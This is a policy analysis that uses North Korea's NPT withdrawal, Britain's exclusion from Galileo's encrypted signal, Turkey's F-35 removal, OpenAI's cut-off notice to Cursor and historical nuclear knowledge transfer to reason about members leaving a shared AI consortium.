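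In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, it unloaded the reactor again within the next few months, and analysts thought this fuel could yield enough plutonium for one to three more devices. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, with a yield of probably less than one kiloton, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

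When North Korea left the treaty, the fuel rods in its storage pond held 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. The reactor could have made about 13 kg more between its restart in early 2003 and its unloading in 2005. By this rough estimate, the stored rods held about two-thirds of the plutonium that North Korea could have separated between leaving the treaty and the test.

North Korea tested a nuclear device 45 months after announcing its withdrawal, but that interval is a poor measure of how long a state needs to build a bomb after leaving. North Korea may have had a usable device well before it tested one, and it had started work long before 2003. The International Peace Institute reports that outside experts disagree about when the weapons work began, with some putting it in the 1970s.

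### What the Security Council did

The IAEA's governing board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed it behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before most governments thought the withdrawal would take effect. Afterwards its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments, but the Council did not demand anything of North Korea.

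China was the main obstacle. It had blocked a statement criticising North Korea the day before, saying that this would complicate diplomacy, and Russia also objected to the Council's involvement. Ford, a former American official, argues in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that both countries tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons where it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, but his account leaves out some of the American role. According to du Preez and Potter, the United States seems to have got the subject onto the agenda in April 2003 but did not press for action, and the war in Iraq had already split the Council.

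China prevented the Security Council from taking binding action on the nuclear programme until North Korea's first nuclear test. Ford writes that China prevented any Council action before then, but in July 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles, the Council adopted a resolution urging it to return to the treaty. On 14 October 2006, five days after the nuclear test, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It demanded that North Korea return to the treaty and give up its nuclear weapons, banned the supply of many weapons and nuclear items, and froze the assets of people and organisations involved in the programme. Further rounds of sanctions followed until 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons.

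### A membership nobody has ruled on

The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them. The IAEA says it cannot decide because it is not a party to the treaty. Governments have contradicted themselves. Le Mon found that the US State Department's 2006 list of treaties in force still named North Korea as a party, and that the Security Council's July 2006 resolution referred to North Korea's obligations under the treaty while urging it to return.

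At review conferences, which the members hold every five years, the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate but not displayed it, to avoid implying either that the country was still a member or that it had left.

The International Peace Institute suggests several reasons for this evasion. If North Korea came back, it would help that there had never been an official withdrawal for other states to copy. If the members accepted that it had left, they would have to either punish it for using a right that the treaty gives it or do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. They would also be recognising a new kind of nuclear power, one that had been a non-nuclear member. Meanwhile, North Korea's return has become something to bargain over.

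The 2026 Review Conference did not settle North Korea's status either. In May, during the conference, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said his country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever", as CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reported. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure mainly to a sentence about Iran. The conference president had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea's delegate regretted that the text no longer had even a simple message on the subject.

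Sources disagree on whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191. That total includes North Korea, since the UN has 193 member states, the Holy See and Palestine have also joined the treaty, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have not. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* (2026) places North Korea outside the treaty. The legal arguments seem to favor the second position, since even critics of the one-day notice mostly accept that three months were enough.

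### Which parts carry over to an AI consortium

North Korea is a single, unusual case. It was poor and isolated, the IAEA had already found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and it was formally still at war. A founding member of an AI consortium would probably share none of these circumstances. The case is of little use for estimating how often members would leave, but better evidence of what happens to stockpiles, seals and notice periods when a member leaves.

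The table pairs what North Korea held with the closest equivalent a former consortium member might hold. Everything in the last column is inferred.

| What North Korea held | Where it came from | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 spent fuel rods | Its own reactor, run while it was a member | A sealed copy of the model weights on its soil |
| A working reactor | Built at home from a published design | A data centre with AI chips |
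| A reprocessing plant | Designed and built at home | Its own methods and software for training models |
| Trained staff | Soviet training, then decades of practice | Engineers who worked for the consortium |
| An alleged enrichment programme | Built in secret, in breach of the treaty | A rival system built in quiet defection |

The 1994 deal stopped North Korea from making more plutonium but left the existing stock, held in spent fuel rods, at Yongbyon, on the same site as the plant that could process it. Seals and cameras could reveal that North Korea was taking the rods, but they could not stop it. An AI consortium would create a close counterpart to the rods only if it gave its members copies of the weights. A sealed copy would be even more useful to a departing member than the rods were, because the member could run the advisor as soon as it broke the seal and had enough chips. Hosting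 the weights centrally or splitting them into encrypted pieces would avoid leaving a departing member with a usable copy.

Saved answers are a weaker match. Like the rods, they build up while a state is a member, and the state has to process them before they give it a capability of its own. The legal position is also similar. Bunn and Rhinelander note that the treaty has usually been read as letting members make plutonium as long as they do not use it for weapons, and a consortium member may likewise collect answers but not put them to the forbidden use. But engineers knew roughly how much plutonium the rods contained and how to get it out, while a state with a million saved answers could not be sure they contained enough to rebuild the advisor. Saved answers are also much easier to copy and hide than 8,000 radioactive rods.

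The treaty had no counterpart to live access, which is probably the largest difference between it and an AI consortium. It gave North Korea no service that the other members could switch off. The fuel oil came from the separate deal with the United States and had stopped two months before the withdrawal. The promised reactors were years late. North Korea therefore gave up very little by leaving, so its case probably understates what a state that relied on a joint advisor would lose.

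Little of North Korea's nuclear programme came from its membership of the treaty. In 2004 France proposed that states leaving the treaty should return nuclear materials and technology that others had supplied. Bunn and Rhinelander could not say what North Korea would have had to return, since much of the Soviet help came before it joined and the rest of the programme was largely its own. A former member of an AI consortium would probably owe more of its capability to the other members, so a duty to return what they had supplied would cover more of it.

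*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* defends the treaty on the ground that its inspectors exposed North Korea's violations, even though they could not prevent the country's withdrawal. The inspectors did so by analysing nuclear waste. Detection would be harder in an AI consortium, because copying saved answers leaves no such residue.

The political side of the case carries over with fewer changes. China could shield North Korea because it has a veto in the Security Council. Under Forethought's draft, Washington could also shield a departing ally, since enforcement needs American votes. But a consortium would find it harder to leave a state's membership undecided for more than twenty years. Chairs of NPT meetings could avoid the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate out of sight, whereas whoever runs the consortium's advisor has to either answer a state's questions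 or refuse them. The members would need to decide beforehand who gives the instruction to answer or refuse, and whether a state that suspends its withdrawal notice has to restart the notice period.

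## Losing a shared service: Britain and Galileo

When Britain left the European Union, it had a shared service to lose, unlike North Korea when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal that anyone can receive and an encrypted one for governments. Britain lost access to the encrypted signal, although British companies had helped to build it. The government then started designing a national replacement but gave up after two years.

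### One system, two signals

A navigation satellite carries very accurate clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and works out how far away the satellite is. Since the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, every measured distance *r* contains the same error:

*r = |x − s| + cb*

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s* is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has to find three coordinates and *b*, so it needs four satellites. A timing error of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 30 centimetres.

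Each satellite broadcasts a long code that looks random. To time the signal, a receiver generates the same code and shifts it until the two match. Galileo publishes the codes for its open signals, so any phone maker can build them in. The codes for its encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), depend on secret keys. A receiver without the current key cannot generate the code and picks up only noise. An attacker without the key also cannot spoof the signal by broadcasting a convincing fake. Encryption gives less protection against jamming, where an attacker drowns out a signal with a stronger one. PRS uses a range of frequencies, so it should keep working even if an enemy jams Galileo's other signals, according to the think tank CER (2018).

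UK government guidance (2018) describes PRS as a service only for government-authorised users. RUSI's *Brexit in Space* gives the police and other emergency services as examples. The *Transposition note for Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2018) explains that each member state using PRS decides independently who on its territory may have it and for what. A state that leaves the EU loses that power. To get access as an outsider, Britain would have needed three agreements with the EU, on satellite navigation, on PRS itself and on the protection of classified information. If the talks failed, Britain would lose access without any vote to expel it.

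Britain kept access to the open signal because a satellite broadcasts to whole regions and cannot easily exclude one country's phones. A former member of an AI consortium could lose all live access unless the consortium also ran a public version of the advisor.

### Two years before departure

Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left the EU on 31 January 2020, with a transition period until the end of that year. By early 2018 the EU was already excluding it from Galileo's security work.

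British ministers said their country had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo. The UK government's *Technical Note*, which set out the British position in May 2018, states that British companies had worked on the satellites' payloads, the ground control system and the PRS software. One of these companies, SSTL of Guildford, had assembled the navigation payloads for most of the satellites. Britain also hosted two Galileo sensor stations in the South Atlantic, on the Falkland Islands and Ascension.

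In January 2018 the European Commission wrote that British involvement in discussions of Galileo's future security "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The EU had chosen Britain to host the back-up security monitoring centre, but moved it to Spain. According to RUSI, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that Brexit was the reason. British officials could no longer attend security discussions about Galileo's development after 2019, and British companies could not bid for secure contracts. Other contracts required companies to plan how they would meet the EU's conditions once Britain had left, which in practice meant moving work to the continent.

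Britain objected that the EU was prejudging the negotiations, and pointed to a joint report of December 2017 under which it remained eligible for EU programmes until 2020. The report had also left space assets out of the divorce bill, and the UK government argued that it had accepted this on the understanding that it would keep full access. If access ended, it wanted to discuss what it had already paid, but it did not get the money back. Its case was also weaker than its tone suggested. European Sources Online's *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service* (2018) records that a parliamentary committee had concluded in April that the EU could exclude the country from PRS.

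During Britain's notice period, the EU in effect restricted its access by subject, which is the rule that seemed best for a joint advisor. Britain kept the ordinary service and lost access to the most sensitive work. British engineers still knew the PRS software they had written, but the EU could keep them from learning about the next version. This protected the EU's secrets but hurt relations somewhat, since Britain took the exclusion as a sign of distrust from countries it was helping to defend.

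Britain also warned that excluding its industry from security work could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. Those figures come from a negotiating paper, so they are probably too high. A member that supplies important parts can do some damage by leaving, but the EU found other suppliers and continued the programme.

### Using the service and helping to build it

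By May 2018 Britain no longer asked to attend Galileo's non-security meetings, to sit on the body that evaluates cryptographic products, or to be able to trigger restrictions on the service except where its own infrastructure was involved. In return it wanted guaranteed use of PRS, enough security information to check the system for itself, and the right to make the security modules for PRS receivers. It also wanted its officials to attend security meetings and its companies to compete for secure contracts.

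The EU offered less. Its chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, said that month that Britain could still use the encrypted signal as an outside country, under an agreement, but could not help develop it. The UK government had already ruled this out, saying that "user access" alone would not give it enough assurance. Armed forces that guide weapons with a signal need to know how it might fail. The government argued that if British engineers stopped working on the design for any length of time, they could no longer vouch for the parts, and that this would be "an irreparable security risk".

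The argument has some force, but Britain did not apply it consistently. It had relied mainly on the American GPS for decades without controlling that system's design, and its armed forces use the encrypted military version of GPS. The same paper also said that Britain needed the contracts to justify paying for Galileo at all. Britain therefore objected to being a mere user partly for security reasons and partly to get work for British companies, and it is hard to say how much each reason counted.

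A former member of an AI consortium might get a similar offer, with paid access to the advisor but no part in training or testing it. Its defence ministry would have more reason to refuse than Britain's did, because an official may have no way to check an answer that is better than any human expert's, whereas a navigator can check a position against a map or a second satellite system. The agriculture ministry would probably accept, since it can try a wheat treatment on one field first. These are inferences, but they suggest that a former member could turn down live access in some subjects.

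On 30 November 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would stop seeking access to Galileo's secure parts, according to ADS's *UK to explore alternatives to the EU's Galileo system* (2018). Britain's rules for licensing PRS had come into force two months earlier. The government revoked them in July 2022 because they no longer worked outside the EU.

Britain gave up PRS before it was fully running, and no British police force or regiment depended on it. The case is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption a sudden loss of live access would cause. The disruption would be much greater for a state whose ministries had put thousands of questions a day to an AI advisor for years.

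### The £92 million study

In August 2018, during the talks, the government set aside £92 million to design a British satellite navigation system. The UK Space Agency led the work, with help from the Ministry of Defence, and planned to take 18 months. The government had already called a national system "economically viable", and RUSI thought the country well placed to build one, though only as a last resort.

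Estimates for the full system ranged from about £3 billion to £5 billion. On 24 September 2020 the government announced it was ending the programme and would look for cheaper and newer ways to provide the same service. British newspapers reported that it had spent about £60 million by then.

The planned study would have cost only 2 or 3 percent of the total for the system. The rest would have gone on making and launching the satellites, building ground stations around the world and running the system. Even £5 billion may have been too low. The EU has committed over €19 billion to Galileo for 2003 to 2027, according to the Polish news report *Nowy dokładniejszy system nawigacji Galileo wprowadza Europa* (Forsal.pl). That sum covers far more than a first set of satellites, including years of operation, so it is only a loose comparison.

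### Why the expertise was not enough

Britain kept the engineers, the companies, their experience of designing parts of Galileo, and whatever the study had produced. It lost the prospect of PRS keys, the secure contracts and its vote on how the system would develop.

Britain also lost some guarantees. EGNOS, a companion system to Galileo, corrects satellite signals over Europe and warns aircraft within seconds if the signals become unreliable. Aircraft over Britain can still receive it, but since June 2021 they have been unable to rely on it for landings, because the agreements guaranteeing the service ended with the transition period. In September 2026 the government was still assessing how to replace it. A former member of an AI consortium could be in a similar position if it kept a copy of the advisor. The copy would still answer questions, but nobody would be responsible for testing it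 or correcting its mistakes.

The engineers could not make up for the missing money, and their experience covered only part of the system because Galileo's work was divided across Europe. A German company built most of the satellites around SSTL's payloads, and the atomic clocks came from Switzerland and Italy. Britain could presumably have spent money to buy or develop what it lacked. An AI consortium might divide its work in the same way, with one member's engineers preparing training data and another's running the chips, so that no single member would leave knowing the whole method.

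The need for a British system was also weaker than it had looked in 2018. British phones, ships and banks could still use the open signals of Galileo and GPS for free, and the armed forces had military GPS. A third system would have been most useful if the United States had cut Britain off or both existing systems had failed, and ministers evidently did not think protection against those risks was worth £5 billion.

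Britain decided not to try to rebuild the shared system when it had two free substitutes and a close ally had a third, so its case leaves open whether a state with good engineers could rebuild one. A state that left a joint advisor far better than anything on the market would have a much stronger reason to build its own. The time and cost would depend on quite different things from the rockets and clocks that a satellite system needs.

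### OneWeb and the return to the ground

Two months before ending the programme, the government had agreed to buy into OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite internet company. Britain and the Indian group Bharti each put in $500 million. Some ministers hoped that OneWeb's satellites might also provide navigation, which was optimistic because they orbited much lower than Galileo's and did not carry the same kind of clocks or navigation transmitters. OneWeb later finished its internet network and merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023, and Britain kept a minority stake. The purchase did not replace PRS, though it may have been a reasonable investment.

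A successor programme then looked at other ways of providing position and time from space, but the policy that came out of it relies much more on ground-based systems. The UK government's *Positioning, navigation and timing overview* proposed a National Timing Centre, to supply accurate time without satellites, and eLoran, a modern version of an old radio navigation system. eLoran's signals come from transmitters on land and are much harder to jam than satellite signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Britain plans to have eLoran partly working by 2028 and fully by 2030, according to GovConExec.

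The government published its latest plans in September 2026, and RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) reprints the chapter on navigation. The main sums are £248 million for the timing centre, £205 million for research on quantum navigation and sensing, £71 million for eLoran and £59 million for European Space Agency programmes. They total £583 million, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for the abandoned satellites. They also buy much less, since eLoran covers only Britain and surrounding waters, although the armed forces are to get mobile transmitters, and the government promises only concept studies by 2030 for a new space system.

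The change of plan makes sense if jamming is the main danger. According to the strategy, losing satellite navigation would cost the economy £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week. A British constellation would have used similar faint signals from a similar height, so a jammer or solar storm that stopped GPS and Galileo might well have stopped it too. Britain largely dropped the aim of having its own system and instead protected itself against the failure of satellite navigation in general.

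Britain still had no access to PRS in spring 2026. After a summit that November, the president of the European Council, António Costa, said that the two sides had expanded their cooperation on space security, as Report.az's *Costa* (2026) reported, but that broad phrase does not mean Britain was given the keys to PRS. Britain has paid to rejoin a less secret programme, Copernicus, which observes the Earth from space. It pays the EU at least £135 million a year under an arrangement that runs until 2027, according to The Next Web's *UK space strategy puts £7.8bn behind defence, satellites and ESA to 2030*. An AI consortium might also find it easier to sell a former member answers about crops and floods than to restore its full access.

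### Turkey and the F-35

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019, days after the first parts of a Russian S-400 air defence system arrived in Ankara. US officials feared that the S-400's radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35. Turkey had been a partner since 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. It says it had paid about $1.4 billion.

Turkey lost the F-35 almost at once. Its pilots and mechanics, who were training in the United States, had to leave by the end of the month, and the jets already built for Turkey stayed there. Replacing Turkey's factories took longer, because Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and the Pentagon needed time to find other suppliers. It first planned to stop buying from Turkey by March 2020, but it let existing contracts run on, some into 2022. The United States could therefore end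 Turkey's access in weeks, but took about three years to end its own reliance on Turkish parts. A consortium that depended on a departing member's data centre or engineers might have the same problem.

Unlike Britain, Turkey continued with a national alternative, the KAAN fighter, which first flew in February 2024. Turkey had started the project years before its removal, so the time between the removal and the first flight does not measure how long a replacement takes. The prototype also used American engines. Turkey could design and assemble a modern fighter but still relied on the country that had excluded it for one of the hardest parts. For a former member of an AI consortium, that part would probably be chips, which few countries can make.

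### The Cursor cut-off

A commercial dispute in 2026 more closely resembles the loss of an AI service. Cursor is a coding tool that gives programmers access to models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November.

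OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. Cursor would keep the existing models during that time but would not get new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable.

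The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and also gained Astra. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. The press suggested that it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, but nobody has confirmed this.

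The case doesn't show what happens after a cut-off, and Cursor had less at stake than a state would. One of its founders said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026). Programmers could also have switched to a rival model, or connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for some tasks. Members of a consortium with the world's best advisor would have no equally good alternative.

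OpenAI's notice terms are still worth copying. A consortium could likewise let a departing member keep using the current version of the advisor during its notice period but withhold every later version. Hospitals and farms would not lose their service overnight, and the member's access would fall further behind with each new release. The member could still collect answers from the old version until the last day. OpenAI seems to have had a similar worry, because the new agreement includes stronger protections on the use of both its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies have given few details about these protections or how OpenAI would find out if SpaceX ignored them.

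## Knowledge scientists carried home from joint nuclear programmes

Britain had been shut out of a joint technical programme before Galileo. During the Second World War, British scientists worked on the atomic bomb with Americans and Canadians, until the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the sharing. That time Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. France, China, Pakistan and North Korea also used knowledge their people had gained in joint programmes or in other countries' laboratories.

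| Programme | What it had from others | Who or what carried it | What was missing | Time to a first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Wartime research on weapons and reactors | Its own scientists | Plutonium plants, and American experience of running them | 6 years from the end of sharing |
| France | Reactor physics and plutonium chemistry | Four scientists from the Montreal laboratory | Plants, and all weapons work | About 14 years from their return |
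| China | Plant designs, equipment and training | Soviet experts, and Chinese staff trained by them | A promised sample bomb, and finished plants | 4 years from the end of Soviet help |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and suppliers' names | A. Q. Khan | Precision manufacturing, and a bomb design | 22 years from his return |
| North Korea | Physics training and published plant designs | Students sent abroad, and technical literature | The plants themselves | 50 years from the first training |

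The last column is not a ranking, because its intervals start from different events and some governments were in no hurry. Pakistan also had a bomb years before it tested one.

### Britain and France after the war

About two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note promising full collaboration after the war, but few people in Washington knew about it, and the American copy was misfiled. So Congress did not know of the promise when it ended the sharing in 1946. The host of an AI consortium could likewise end sharing by ordinary legislation, especially if its promise to the other members was not in a treaty.

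The British government decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb and put William Penney, a Los Alamos veteran, in charge of it. It also employed Klaus Fuchs, another Los Alamos veteran, who had been spying for Moscow. Dennis (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Britain and the Soviet Union therefore had the same source, though the Soviet Union had only his documents while Britain had Fuchs himself. Both still had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans already knew how to do. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in 1949, after four years, slightly longer than the original American project had taken.

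The Soviet Union had the documents and finished its bomb three years before Britain, which had the scientists. The gap was probably due more to money than to documents, since Stalin gave his programme almost unlimited resources and Britain was close to bankruptcy.

Britain's main gap was in making plutonium. The Americans had kept British scientists away from Hanford, the site that produced it, so Britain had people who understood the weapon but nobody who had run such a plant. Its engineers built two reactors at Windscale, and the first started in October 1950. British chemists still working in Canada developed the process for separating the plutonium. The first plutonium metal was ready in spring 1952, and Britain tested the bomb about six months later.

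The United States resumed sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. By then Britain had something to offer in return, and the Americans had fewer secrets left to keep from it. A former member of an AI consortium might likewise find it easier to rejoin if it had rebuilt the advisor.

The French started with less knowledge. A handful of French scientists spent the war at the Montreal laboratory, a British-Canadian project that worked on reactors and plutonium but not on weapons. Four of them then joined France's atomic energy commission, founded in October 1945. Lew Kowarski, who had led construction of Canada's first reactor, had a French one running by December 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt had learned plutonium chemistry in Chicago and Montreal, and in November 1949 he and his colleagues isolated France's first few milligrams of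 plutonium.

A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium, and France's first large plant for separating it, at Marcoule, started up only in 1958. The first French test followed in February 1960. The 14 years between the scientists' return and that test overstate the technical difficulty, because French governments did not commit to a bomb until the mid-1950s and the atomic energy commission's first scientific head opposed making one. Even so, the returning scientists got a laboratory process working in under four years, and moving from there to a factory took about nine more.

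### Dubna and the end of Soviet help to China

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, is probably the closest thing in nuclear history to a scientific consortium with members who later built bombs. Eleven socialist states, including China and North Korea, founded it in March 1956 and divided the costs, with China paying about a fifth. The institute did open research in nuclear and particle physics and did not work on weapons.

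Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist, became a vice-director of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna and led a team there that discovered a new particle. He went home at the end of 1960 and joined China's weapons programme a few months later. Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist, also worked at the institute before joining the weapons programme. China wanted their ability to run a large experiment or check a difficult calculation, so neither man needed to take any secrets.

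Dubna's contribution to China's weapons programme is easy to exaggerate. Several of China's leading weapons scientists had trained in Western Europe or the United States before 1950, including Wang, who had a doctorate from Berlin. China left the institute in 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, and probably lost little by leaving.

Direct Soviet help mattered more. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) describes how the Soviet Union supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on China. It had also promised a sample bomb, but in June 1959 it told Beijing that it would not deliver one. In the summer of 1960 it called all its experts home.

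China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, using uranium rather than the plutonium that the first four nuclear powers had used in their first tests. When the Soviet experts left, the Lanzhou enrichment plant was much closer to completion than the plutonium plant, so Chinese engineers concentrated on Lanzhou and had enriched uranium by January 1964. China's route to a bomb therefore seems to have been decided by when Soviet help stopped. A former member of an AI consortium might likewise choose its methods according to which parts of the work it had seen finished.

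North Korea also sent people to Dubna and other Soviet institutes, a few hundred over several decades by common estimates. The Soviet Union gave it a small research reactor, which started up at Yongbyon in 1965. The first nuclear test came half a century after the first training, so the training cannot have determined how fast the programme moved.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that almost every state with a successful programme sent some of its first nuclear scientists abroad, often officially for civil energy, and then brought them home to train others. These states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran South Africa's atomic energy board. Another future head of the board, Waldo Stumpf, had worked on the West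 German fast breeder reactor at Karlsruhe.

Carrigan thinks that after the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about Russian weapons scientists moving abroad when they should have watched the foreign scientists who trained in Russia and then went home. Those governments paid the Russian scientists to stay, and the mass departure they feared never came. Meanwhile, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003.

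Her cases are mostly states that got a bomb or came close, so they cannot show how often foreign training leads to a bomb. Many countries, including Denmark, Norway, Peru and Portugal, have trained nuclear scientists and run research reactors without trying to build a weapon.

### A. Q. Khan and the URENCO drawings

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the enrichment company URENCO under a 1970 treaty. Its plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner. He never worked for URENCO itself, but in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo translating German centrifuge documents.

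Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and the names of firms that sold the parts. The names may have been as useful as the designs, since Pakistan could not make many of the parts and bought them in Europe. It was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s.

A contractor's employee from a non-member country took the knowledge out of URENCO. None of the three members had left or broken the treaty, so even the strictest exit clause would have made no difference.

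China also helped Pakistan, but Kroenig and Dennis disagree about how much that help mattered. Kroenig reports that China supplied a bomb design, enriched uranium and enrichment technology between 1981 and 1986, and that its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working. He thinks Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without this help. Dennis, who relies on press reports for this case, thinks the design and the uranium did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build the weapon. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, eight years after the reported gift. This supports Dennis on speed, although Kroenig could still be right that Pakistan needed the design.

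Khan later sold centrifuge technology to others. Iran had the designs and all the materials, but Carrigan describes how many of its centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Its engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat on them. Because the technicians had not learned to wear gloves, Iran lost some machines and probably a few weeks.

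Libya did much worse than Iran. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have used one. The government gave up the programme in 2003. The difference was probably the staff, since Iran had engineers who could investigate a failure and Libya had very few. If the same is true of AI, a former consortium member with a million saved answers but no experienced engineers would be closer to Libya's position than Iran's.

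### Yongbyon's published models

North Korea reportedly modelled its small reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon on Western European designs, neither of which was secret. The reactor resembles the gas-cooled type at Calder Hall, which Britain opened in 1956. In 1994 Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government did not know whether North Korea had used British plans. He acknowledged "generic similarities" between the reactors and said the British designs were unclassified and had appeared in technical journals.

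The Yongbyon reprocessing plant was reportedly modelled on that of Eurochemic, a company owned jointly by more than a dozen European states. Eurochemic ran its plant at Mol in Belgium from 1966 to 1974. One of the company's purposes was to spread knowledge of reprocessing among its members, and it also published a good deal about its process. The only evidence for the link is a resemblance that Western specialists have noted, which does not contradict the chief engineer's claim that the design was home-grown. A designer can learn from published descriptions which process works and roughly what equipment it needs, but must still do most of the detailed engineering.

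A published design evidently did not make construction fast for North Korea. Britain built the first Calder Hall reactor in about three years. North Korea took about six, from 1980 to 1986, to build a reactor with roughly a tenth of the output, and then four more to build the reprocessing plant. The comparison is rough because North Korea was a far poorer country.

Iraq got less out of the open literature. Carrigan mentions that a 1960 report by centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe helped Iraq's scientists with their own centrifuges. But according to Kroenig, Iraq failed with centrifuges and three other methods between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on an electromagnetic one.

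Eurochemic may have given useful knowledge to a state that was never a member, which is a worrying precedent for an AI consortium. If a consortium published its early methods, as CFG proposes for early models, former members and outsiders could read them equally well.

### Measuring the effect of assistance

National histories mostly cover states that built bombs, so several political scientists have tried to measure the effect of assistance across all countries. Kroenig counts only sensitive assistance, which he defines as help making weapons, the supply of a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that could produce it. He excludes training, scientific exchanges and reactors. By this definition, twelve states received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan)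 had received such assistance.

He uses a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the baseline risk, each *x* is a characteristic of the state, and each *b* measures how strongly that characteristic affects the risk. For sensitive assistance, *x* is 1 if the state has ever received it and 0 otherwise, so assistance multiplies the risk by exp(*b*). After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig finds that *b* is 2.093, which makes the risk about eight times as high, an increase of 711 percent.

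The baseline is very low, though. If a state had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring the bomb each year, assistance would raise that chance to about eight in a thousand. Industrial capacity matters more in the same model. States that make their own steel and have more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity have about 31 times the risk of similar states below that level.

The estimate is also imprecise. Kroenig's data cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years, but only three recipients got the bomb, and his standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 28 times. The result holds when he removes China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time. Some of the coding is puzzling. He presents Egypt as a state that failed because it had no supplier, yet his list shows France helping it with reprocessing in 1980.

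In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studies civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and finds, more broadly, that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Kroenig was one of four scholars who replied in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Their definitions differ on the main point, since Kroenig's leaves out the training that Fuhrmann considers dangerous.

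The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, find that states receiving its help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making fuel and dealing with it after use, have been more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA was therefore spreading relevant skills as well as checking what states did with them. A consortium that trained its members' engineers and policed their national projects would be in the same position.

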